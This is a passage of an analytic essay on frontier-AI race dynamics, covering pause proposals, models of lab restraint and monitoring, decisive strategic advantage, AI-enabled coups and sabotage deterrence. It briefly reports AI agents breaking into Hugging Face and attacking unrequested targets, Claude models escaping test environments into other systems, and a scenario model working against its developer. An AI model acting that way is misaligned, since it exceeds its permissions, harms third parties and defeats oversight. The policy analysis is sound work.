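In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and agree on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would judge. Anthropic warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a lab that secretly carried on could take the lead. A single lab could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mainly change who was in front.

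Proposals for some of these terms have existed for a while. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that labs test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. Verifying compliance across borders is much harder, and no system for doing so exists yet. Anthropic could therefore sincerely accept its own conditions and never have to pause.

Critics questioned Anthropic's call for its rivals to slow down. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* quotes Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, who thought the company wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take, with its share sale approaching. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump on AI, accused it of warning about catastrophe and then racing ahead anyway. The blogger Reece (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic self-improvement,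 pause* that a pause is convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, since the revenue would continue while its competitors stopped.

Reece is right about the incentive, because a pause that binds every lab keeps the leader in first place. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz on the protection of incumbents. How much government intervention would favour the leaders depends on the rule. A safety audit that costs every company the same would hurt a start-up most, while a limit on frontier research would barely affect a lab that is a year behind.

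In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately advancing AI more slowly than is possible. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that society would have "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

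In September, Amodei went further and wrote that the industry must slow down. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

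His plan has three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and said OpenAI would accept such evaluators too, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). Elon Musk also agreed. Fudenberg and Koh list Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the supporters.

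*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that President Trump disagreed, saying that pacing would give China a competitive advantage, and that he called the essay's whole premise a "sick conspiracy" two days after it appeared. His administration was less hostile to the first step. Later that month, it and AI companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommended measures similar to Amodei's evaluators.

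The objection about China is strong against a long pause, but much weaker against a pause shorter than the year or so that the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up. In *America First*, mtslive asks whether the United States could slow down alone, given how much Chinese progress seems to depend on frontier American models. If those models improve more slowly, Chinese labs have less to distil or steal.

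OpenAI did hold back a model that month. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on September 28 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). This is good evidence that a leading lab will give up a release for safety during a close race, but weaker evidence that it will give up its place in the race, because a lab that shelves one model can keep training the next. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

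At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He wrote that Anthropic had at times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. But he thinks a safety-minded lab has more influence on the others when it is in front, though he admits that its being in front speeds up the whole field. A lab that believes this has a safety reason to keep its lead as well as a safety reason to use it to slow down.

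By December the leading labs had agreed to more outside scrutiny and had delayed some models, but none had announced a lasting cut in its research.

### When rivals can restrain each other

Gan's model of three racing labs suggests that competition gives each lab a strong reason to hurry. Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would still slow down without a government forcing them.

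Their model has two firms. Each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability A is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold X, which stands for progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g that is slower than racing. As long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster may strike at any moment, and the risk grows or at least stays the same as the distance A − X increases. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, firm i earns profits at the rate

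e^(αA_i − βA_j),

where j is its rival. A firm's own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β.

A disaster would ruin the leader too, so it has a selfish reason to be careful. In the equilibrium with restraint, it advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and waits until either safety or the racing follower catches up. The leader may enter the danger zone because being ahead is profitable, but it stops when the added risk to its future profits outweighs the gain. Once the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, both advance at speed g.

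This restraint holds only if racing is dangerous enough. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger by the effective hazard, the constant yearly risk that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the actual, changing risk does. Two cutoffs matter:

- (1 − g)(α − β) is how much faster each firm's profits grow if both race than if both keep pace with safety. If the hazard is lower than this, the firms race.
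- (1 − g)α is how much profit growth a leader loses by slowing down while its rival races regardless. If the hazard is higher than this, racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down even briefly.

As an illustration, suppose safety advances half as fast as a racing firm (g = 0.5), α is 0.2 and β is 0.1. The right-hand column shows what happens if self-improvement doubles the firms' top speed but does nothing for safety.

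| What the firms can sustain | Yearly hazard | Yearly hazard if top speed doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Only racing | Below 5% | Below 15% |
| Racing or pacing | 5% to 10% | 15% to 30% |
| Only pacing | Above 10% | Above 30% |

In the middle row, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both would be better off if both paced, but neither can achieve that by slowing down alone if its rival will race regardless. Public promises like Altman's and Musk's might help if the other labs believe them.

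Based on the right-hand column, self-improvement seems to make restraint harder, because a firm that slows down gives up more. The hazard would probably rise too, since capability would get further ahead of safety. If AI sped up safety research as much as capability research, a firm would give up relatively less by slowing down. This is a reason for labs to put their automated researchers to work on safety before they need to pause.

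Delaying too long can also rule out restraint. If safety is already far behind, the leader in the model never stops, because it would have to wait a long time for the threshold to catch up, and the AI it already has would keep producing risk throughout.

Hidden progress weakens this restraint. Fudenberg and Koh model it as a deployment lag, during which a firm's advances also produce neither profits nor risk. With a lag of six months, a firm can race in secret while its rival moves at half speed, and build a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before the rival can respond. In the middle row of the table, pacing then survives only if the lag is short enough. (In the bottom row it survives any lag, and in the top row none.)

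With the numbers above and a discount rate of 25% a year, a six-month lag raises the lowest hazard at which pacing works from 5% to about 5.5%. At double speed, the lag raises it from 15% to about 16.5%. These effects are small because a secret lead earns the cheat only somewhat higher profits, but they would be much larger if a few months' lead could decide the race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten or remove the lag, so Amodei's first step could make his second more stable.

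The model assumes that both firms agree on the risk, but real labs may not. If one lab thinks the risk is 20% a year and the other thinks it is 2%, the second has no reason to slow down, and the first has to decide whether to do so alone.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan describes a further problem with agreements between countries. If two countries stop improving their AI but keep buying chips, the capability gap between them stays the same while the time needed to close it shrinks. A follower that breaks the agreement in its second year has far more compute than one that breaks it on the first day.

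Gan starts with the 12-month catch-up time of his main scenario and assumes each country's compute doubles every six months. After a year of pausing, a follower that cheated could catch up in 8.61 months, and after two years in 5.74. The leader has to detect the cheating and restart its own programme within that time.

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to prevent this. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, on an arbitrary scale where an open race is worth 1. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1 if the other side finds out in time. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating no better than complying, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. But as the follower's catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32%, which costs more. Neither country will pay more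 than 1.5, its whole gain from avoiding a race.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring cost to each country | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out at month 18.9, after which the countries would no longer choose to cooperate. If monitoring cost half as much, they could cooperate until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. By then, the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. Cooperation would end at month 14.8 if the leader needed a month to restart, and at month 25.5 with a verified promise to do equal amounts of safety research.

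All these dates are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence about what governments want or what inspections would cost. Gan also counts being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the simulation, a leader that waits out all 36 months while the follower cheats from the start still reaches superhuman science first, because the follower has nobody to borrow from once it is in front. If all that mattered was who got there first, cheating would gain the follower nothing. The shrinking response time is a more reliable result than the dates, since it follows from growing compute alone.

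Rivals with similar resources would have less time to reach an agreement. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, its catch-up time of 4.4 months would be too short for an agreement even at the start, at Gan's baseline cost. The leading American labs are closer to this case than to one where the follower is much weaker. But their government could require inspections, so an agreement among them wouldn't have to depend on each lab judging it worthwhile.

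Gan also estimates how a pause would change the probability of catastrophe, which is 80% if nobody slows down. If the leader alone stops for 12 months and does safety research, the probability falls to 29%. If it devotes all its chips to customers during those months instead, the probability is 71%, so the benefit depends largely on how the leader uses the time. A joint pause of 12 months gives 27%, hardly better than the leader pausing alone, but a joint pause can last longer, and one of 24 months gives 7%.

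These figures again use the AI Futures Project's guess of 75% for a full-speed takeoff. They also assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches superhuman science. If a careless follower remains dangerous after that, the risk is 94% when the leader pauses alone and 79% with the joint 24-month pause. In that case, the leader's own caution can't make the world much safer unless the leader can also make its rival's AI safer.

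### Slowing down without losing the lead

A leader doesn't have to choose between full speed and a complete stop. The AI Futures Project proposes four rules that the US government could impose on American labs:

- **A temporary pause.** Labs would spend all their compute on serving customers until the government had something better in place.
- **Compute floors.** Labs would spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving about 5% for making AI more capable.
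- **Older models for research.** Labs could use AI for AI research only if it had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- **A risk cap.** Outside assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's work was, and the company would have to stay below a limit, such as a 1% existential risk per month.

The compute floors would be a drastic change for Anthropic, which has been spending less than a third of its compute budget on serving customers. Publication is meant to deter cheating, because a lab that disguised capability research as safety work would pay for all of the research and share the results with its competitors.

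Gan simulated versions of these rules with a foreign follower that keeps racing. The table shows the leader's smallest margin, measured as the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The last column again assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger.

| Rule | Smallest margin | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 months | 80% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 0 | 29% |
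| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 0 (loses the lead) | 71% |
| Compute floors (5% capability research, 25% safety) | 4.5 months | 41% |
| Older models for research | 3.9 months | 87% |
| Risk cap | 1.5 months | 97% |

On these numbers, compute floors are the best compromise. They spread the delay over the whole period, so the leader keeps some time to respond. The risk cap and the rule about older models slow the leader mainly near the end, when its AI is most capable, so the follower nearly catches up just as its own AI becomes most dangerous.

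The AI Futures Project reaches almost the opposite conclusion about timing. It would rather slow down late, because the danger is greatest then and the AI is good enough to help with safety research. It considers a well-run risk cap the ideal rule, and estimates that one could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Part of the disagreement is about the cap's design, since Gan's doesn't respond to the follower, whereas the AI Futures Project would loosen its limit if China sped up. Loosening the cap whenever a rival gets close would protect the lead better, but it would also allow the most risk when the danger is greatest.

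The rule about older models has another weakness in a race. Labs could still sell their newest models, which the AI Futures Project counts as an advantage because the public would see them before labs used them to speed up research. But a foreign rival that got access to a new model could use it for research immediately, while the lab that built it would have to wait nine months.

The best time to start slowing down is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to start now. Slowing down early uses up part of the lead while AI is less dangerous. But the AI Futures Project thinks that if American labs used the time to improve their weak security, they could reach superhuman AI with a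 larger lead over China than if they had raced and had their models stolen.

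## When a lead becomes decisive, and who could stop it

A leader that doesn't slow down might get so far ahead that nobody else could stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, called this a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has this advantage if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", whether or not it chooses to use them.

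A decisive lead requires much more than market dominance. A company with 90% of the world's AI sales would still need electricity, suppliers and permission to operate, and a court could break it up. Being first isn't enough either. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it had few bombs at first and couldn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own, with some help from spies.

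### From a technical lead to dominance

A lab's lead becomes decisive only if its AI is far more capable than anyone else's. The lab must also turn that capability into money, cyber power or military power before anyone finds an effective way to counter it.

Self-improvement could produce a wide gap quickly, like the 256-fold one in the earlier example of two labs six months apart. But leaks or diminishing returns could keep the gap much smaller, and the leader might have only a limited time to use its lead.

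Hacking is probably the fastest way to convert a lead into power, because it needs no factories. AI models have already broken into Hugging Face, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Still, breaking into a country's computers falls far short of controlling the country, because its government could disconnect important machines, restore others from backups and respond with force.

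Military power would be more decisive, but it takes longer to build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that advanced AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that lets nothing through. Either could leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Sceptics add that even a brilliant design must be procured and produced before an army can use it.

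Rivals might also steal the technology before the leader can use it. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. How long the lead lasts therefore matters as much as how large it is.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario of these events. The leader is a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start 3 to 9 months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research. This AI speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5 by early 2026, 3 by January 2027, and 10 by June of that year.

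*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. The thieves use an employee's credentials to copy them in small pieces from 25 servers in less than two hours. The United States responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, but they do little damage because China has moved much of its compute to a site with no outside connections.

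The table shows DeepCent's lag and how much progress it represents. The last column multiplies the lag by OpenBrain's speed at that date. This somewhat overstates the later gaps because OpenBrain was slower at the start of each lag.

| Date in the scenario | Speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress | DeepCent's lag | Equivalent progress without AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.5 times normal | 6 months | 9 months |
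| August 2027 | 25 times normal | 2 months | 50 months |
| September 2027 | 50 times normal | 2 months | 100 months |

Theft and copying cut the lag by two-thirds, but the capability gap still grows about tenfold. American officials begin to worry that even a lead of a few months could leave an opponent defenceless.

The US government mostly makes OpenBrain stronger. After the theft, it adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. Smaller American labs ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but by then the company has the president's support. The White House draws up plans to seize the smaller labs' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. It also asks for a plan to bomb Chinese data centres. When OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model is working against the company, managers hesitate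 to shelve it because DeepCent is only two months behind.

Real events have matched part of the scenario. By Cotra's reasoning, Anthropic's doubled pace in the autumn of 2026 implies that its algorithms were improving two to three times as fast as before, which is close to the scenario's figure for January 2027. But the scenario has one clear leader, while Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level.

AI 2027 did not treat 2027 as certain. At publication, its authors' median forecasts for AI that could match the best engineers at any coding task ranged from 2028 to 2030, though some thought 2027 was the most likely year. The AI Futures Project has published several updates since, including one in April 2026 subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" By August 2026, its members' medians for the full automation of software engineering ranged from 2027 to 2030. The two milestones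 differ slightly, but the forecasts seem to be close to where they started.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might also come to dominate without hacking or attacking anyone. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the estimates of r discussed earlier, asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the country that leads in AI could grow until it produced nearly all of the world's output.

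Under ordinary exponential growth it couldn't, because two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson's argument requires growth to accelerate. Once AI and robots can do most work, a country can spend its output on more of them, which produce more output, and so on. He represents this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size Y:

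dY/dt = kY², so Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t).

Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output, everyone else has 40%, and the two sides don't trade or copy each other. We choose k so that the leader's output would become infinite after 20 years. That is impossible, so the equation must stop holding before then.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
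| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% |

Everyone else stays exactly ten years behind. As with the two labs that share nothing, the gap can keep growing even when the lag in years is fixed.

The leader needs more than half of world output for this to work. If it starts with 25%, about the United States' share today, and the other countries trade freely, they act as one larger economy and outgrow the leader. Davidson points out that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he thinks a comparable rise could take the US to about 70%. The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

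But no country can make everything it needs. If the US stopped trading, it would have to reproduce the work of suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Davidson replies that even if ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep its share and could still outgrow the rest. If economies were doubling every few weeks by then, the leader would soon recover. It could also threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate better terms.

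He takes the spread of technology more seriously. The leader has to invent each new technology, while others can copy it, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US, so an American AI might earn the most by showing German workers how to build robots in German factories. Germany would then have robots that could build more robots.

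Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would. The effort would make the leader poorer in the short run, and Americans might not want to shut out other democracies. He thinks the most likely candidate is an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, and current chip controls are a small step in that direction.

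A LessWrong commenter thought *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* gave too much weight to leaks. Once AI does all the research, the commenter argued, no human would know the important secrets, so foreign governments would have nobody to recruit as a spy. Even a small country could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a good argument about research secrets, but keeping them would do little to stop customers from copying the products.

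A lead gained this way might still be temporary. Once the leader approached the limits of technology, its growth would slow and the others would catch up. To stay ahead, the leader could claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system would have an enormous and lasting advantage. Davidson doesn't know whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

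He considers a single company less likely to succeed, though "strikingly plausible". The company would have to gain a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research first and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Before losing that monopoly, it would have to acquire more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company began with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

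The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AI could do most human work. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months, and passing $400 trillion would take nearly nine years. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible because the company's AI would be much stronger after a burst of self-improvement. But nobody could miss an industrial build-up on this scale, so the company would also have to persuade governments not to interfere or prevent them from doing so.

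### Taking over a government

A small group wouldn't need to outgrow its government if it could take control of that government. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove a safeguard against this. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI can do those jobs and obeys only a few people, such refusals matter much less.

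The report considers this more dangerous when one project is far ahead. Its leaders might be the only people with access to the AI that is best at hacking, planning and designing weapons. Nobody else would have AI good enough to detect or resist what they were doing. They could also train secret loyalties into models that the government and the army later relied on.

An army would need time to hand important jobs to AI, and that delay would give others a chance to insist on safeguards. Several labs at about the same level could also inspect one another's models for hidden loyalties. This is an argument for having more than one leading lab, but in Gan's model of racing labs, a catastrophe was less likely with fewer competitors. A merger that reduced the pressure to race could make it easier for a few people to seize power.

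### What could hold a leader back

People who doubt that any lab could gain a decisive advantage often argue that physical work would slow the leader down. AI can write software in minutes, but a factory takes much longer to build and a new weapon needs testing. If progress in software is much faster than progress elsewhere, the leader may have brilliant plans that it can't carry out for years, and by then its rivals may have equally good AI.

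Everyone else would also have AI, though a weaker kind. Suppose the leader has a fifth of the world's AI chips. If its software is twice as efficient as everyone else's, its AI can do only half as much work as all the rest combined. To do more than the rest, the leader would need software more than four times as efficient. Six months of progress at recent rates would not be enough, but the 256-fold advantage in the earlier example would let the leader do 64 times as much work as everyone else combined. So widely available AI offers good protection against a leader with a modest advantage, but very little against one that has undergone an intelligence explosion. This comparison measures only the amount of work, and the leader's AI could also find plans that weaker systems never would.

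The leader also depends on chip makers, data-centre owners, customers and investors, any of whom could withdraw support. Cutting off new chips would do little to stop a lab from improving its software for six months on the chips it already had. The owner of a data centre could act much faster by switching it off.

History also gives some reason to doubt that a lead would become decisive. No company has ever out-innovated the rest of the world combined. Robin Hanson points out that farming and industry spread widely. Industry spread even though Britain tried to keep its secrets by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843, and Britain never came close to producing half of the world's output.

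This record is good evidence about technologies that people develop and carry from place to place over decades, but weaker evidence about a lab whose researchers are AI systems that never change jobs and could do years of work in a few months. Together, the objections make a decisive advantage unlikely for a lab that is a few months ahead at today's pace, but they are much less reassuring if progress becomes ten or more times faster.

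### What the leader's own government could do

A lab has no army, and the police can reach its staff, its offices and many of its data centres. A government could stop the lab by cutting off its electricity, but recognising in time that the lab should be stopped is harder.

American oversight is voluntary for now. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let Commerce Department officials evaluate new models before public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Such reviews could miss models that a lab keeps for its own research.

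The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further in this respect, because it also covers training. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI.) Mascellino describes four layers of protection that companies should put in place:

- **Internal controls** to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks.
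- **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** to make its own assessment of the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** to receive everyone's reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

On December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have the board committees review their compliance by then.

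The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but it leaves open the possibility of future laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

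These measures could reveal a dangerous model earlier, but they would do much less about a runaway lead. The auditor reports to the company's own board, whose members may want the company to win. The controls concern how models behave, so a lab could pass every check while its well-behaved AI put it far ahead of all its rivals. A government that wanted warning of such a lead would need regular figures on how fast the lab's research was progressing, and the authority to act on them.

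The government could also take a lab over. That would bring the lead under public control without ending it, and the government might widen it by adding other companies' chips, as officials plan to do in *AI 2027*. A single state project would also create the conditions that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about. A government that relied on the lab's AI, or feared that China would benefit from any delay, might not want to intervene.

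### Threats of sabotage from rival states

Other countries can't regulate an American lab, but they could try to damage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that threats of sabotage may soon keep the major powers from racing to superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that nuclear powers wouldn't attack each other because both would be destroyed. They say they are describing a situation that may arise, not calling for attacks.

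Under MAIM, a country close to building a dominant AI would hold back because it would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals might start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that such threats would slow both sides down, while an ordinary race speeds both up.

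States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. But Iran and Germany had no nuclear weapons at the time, and North Korea had only a small arsenal, which it kept despite the attacks. China and the United States could do each other far more harm in retaliation.

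*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that the threats also work only if each side can see what the other is doing and can disrupt it. Each side could observe a slow build-up of huge new data centres fairly well by satellite, but might not be able to see an intelligence explosion on existing chips.

Suppose a rival takes three months to notice that a lab's AI is improving itself, two to confirm it and decide what to do, and one to attack. If the lab's software normally doubles every six months, it will have doubled once before the attack, or eight times if automation has made the research eight times faster. By then the lab's AI might be good enough to block a cyberattack, and the lab could have copied its weights and methods to other sites.

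Secrecy creates a different danger, because a government may misjudge how close its rival is to a decisive lead. Suppose the government thinks that domination by its rival would be ten times as bad as the conflict it would start by attacking. If it expects the attack to work, it should attack once it puts the chance of domination above 10%. When labs hide their progress, a worried government could easily reach 10% by mistake and attack a project that was nowhere near a decisive lead, or just as easily miss a real one.

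Better defences could make matters worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if labs become very good at resisting hacking and covert sabotage, missiles will be the only remaining threat, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable. In *AI 2027*, for example, the White House starts to plan for bombing after American cyberattacks on DeepCent fail. Yet labs need strong security to prevent the theft of their models, so they can't simply leave themselves open to sabotage.

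MAIM therefore seems most useful against a slow, visible project and least reliable against a fast or secret one. It also assumes that the threatened government controls its own labs and knows what they are building. China could threaten the United States over a project that American officials knew little about, and they might deny it in good faith.
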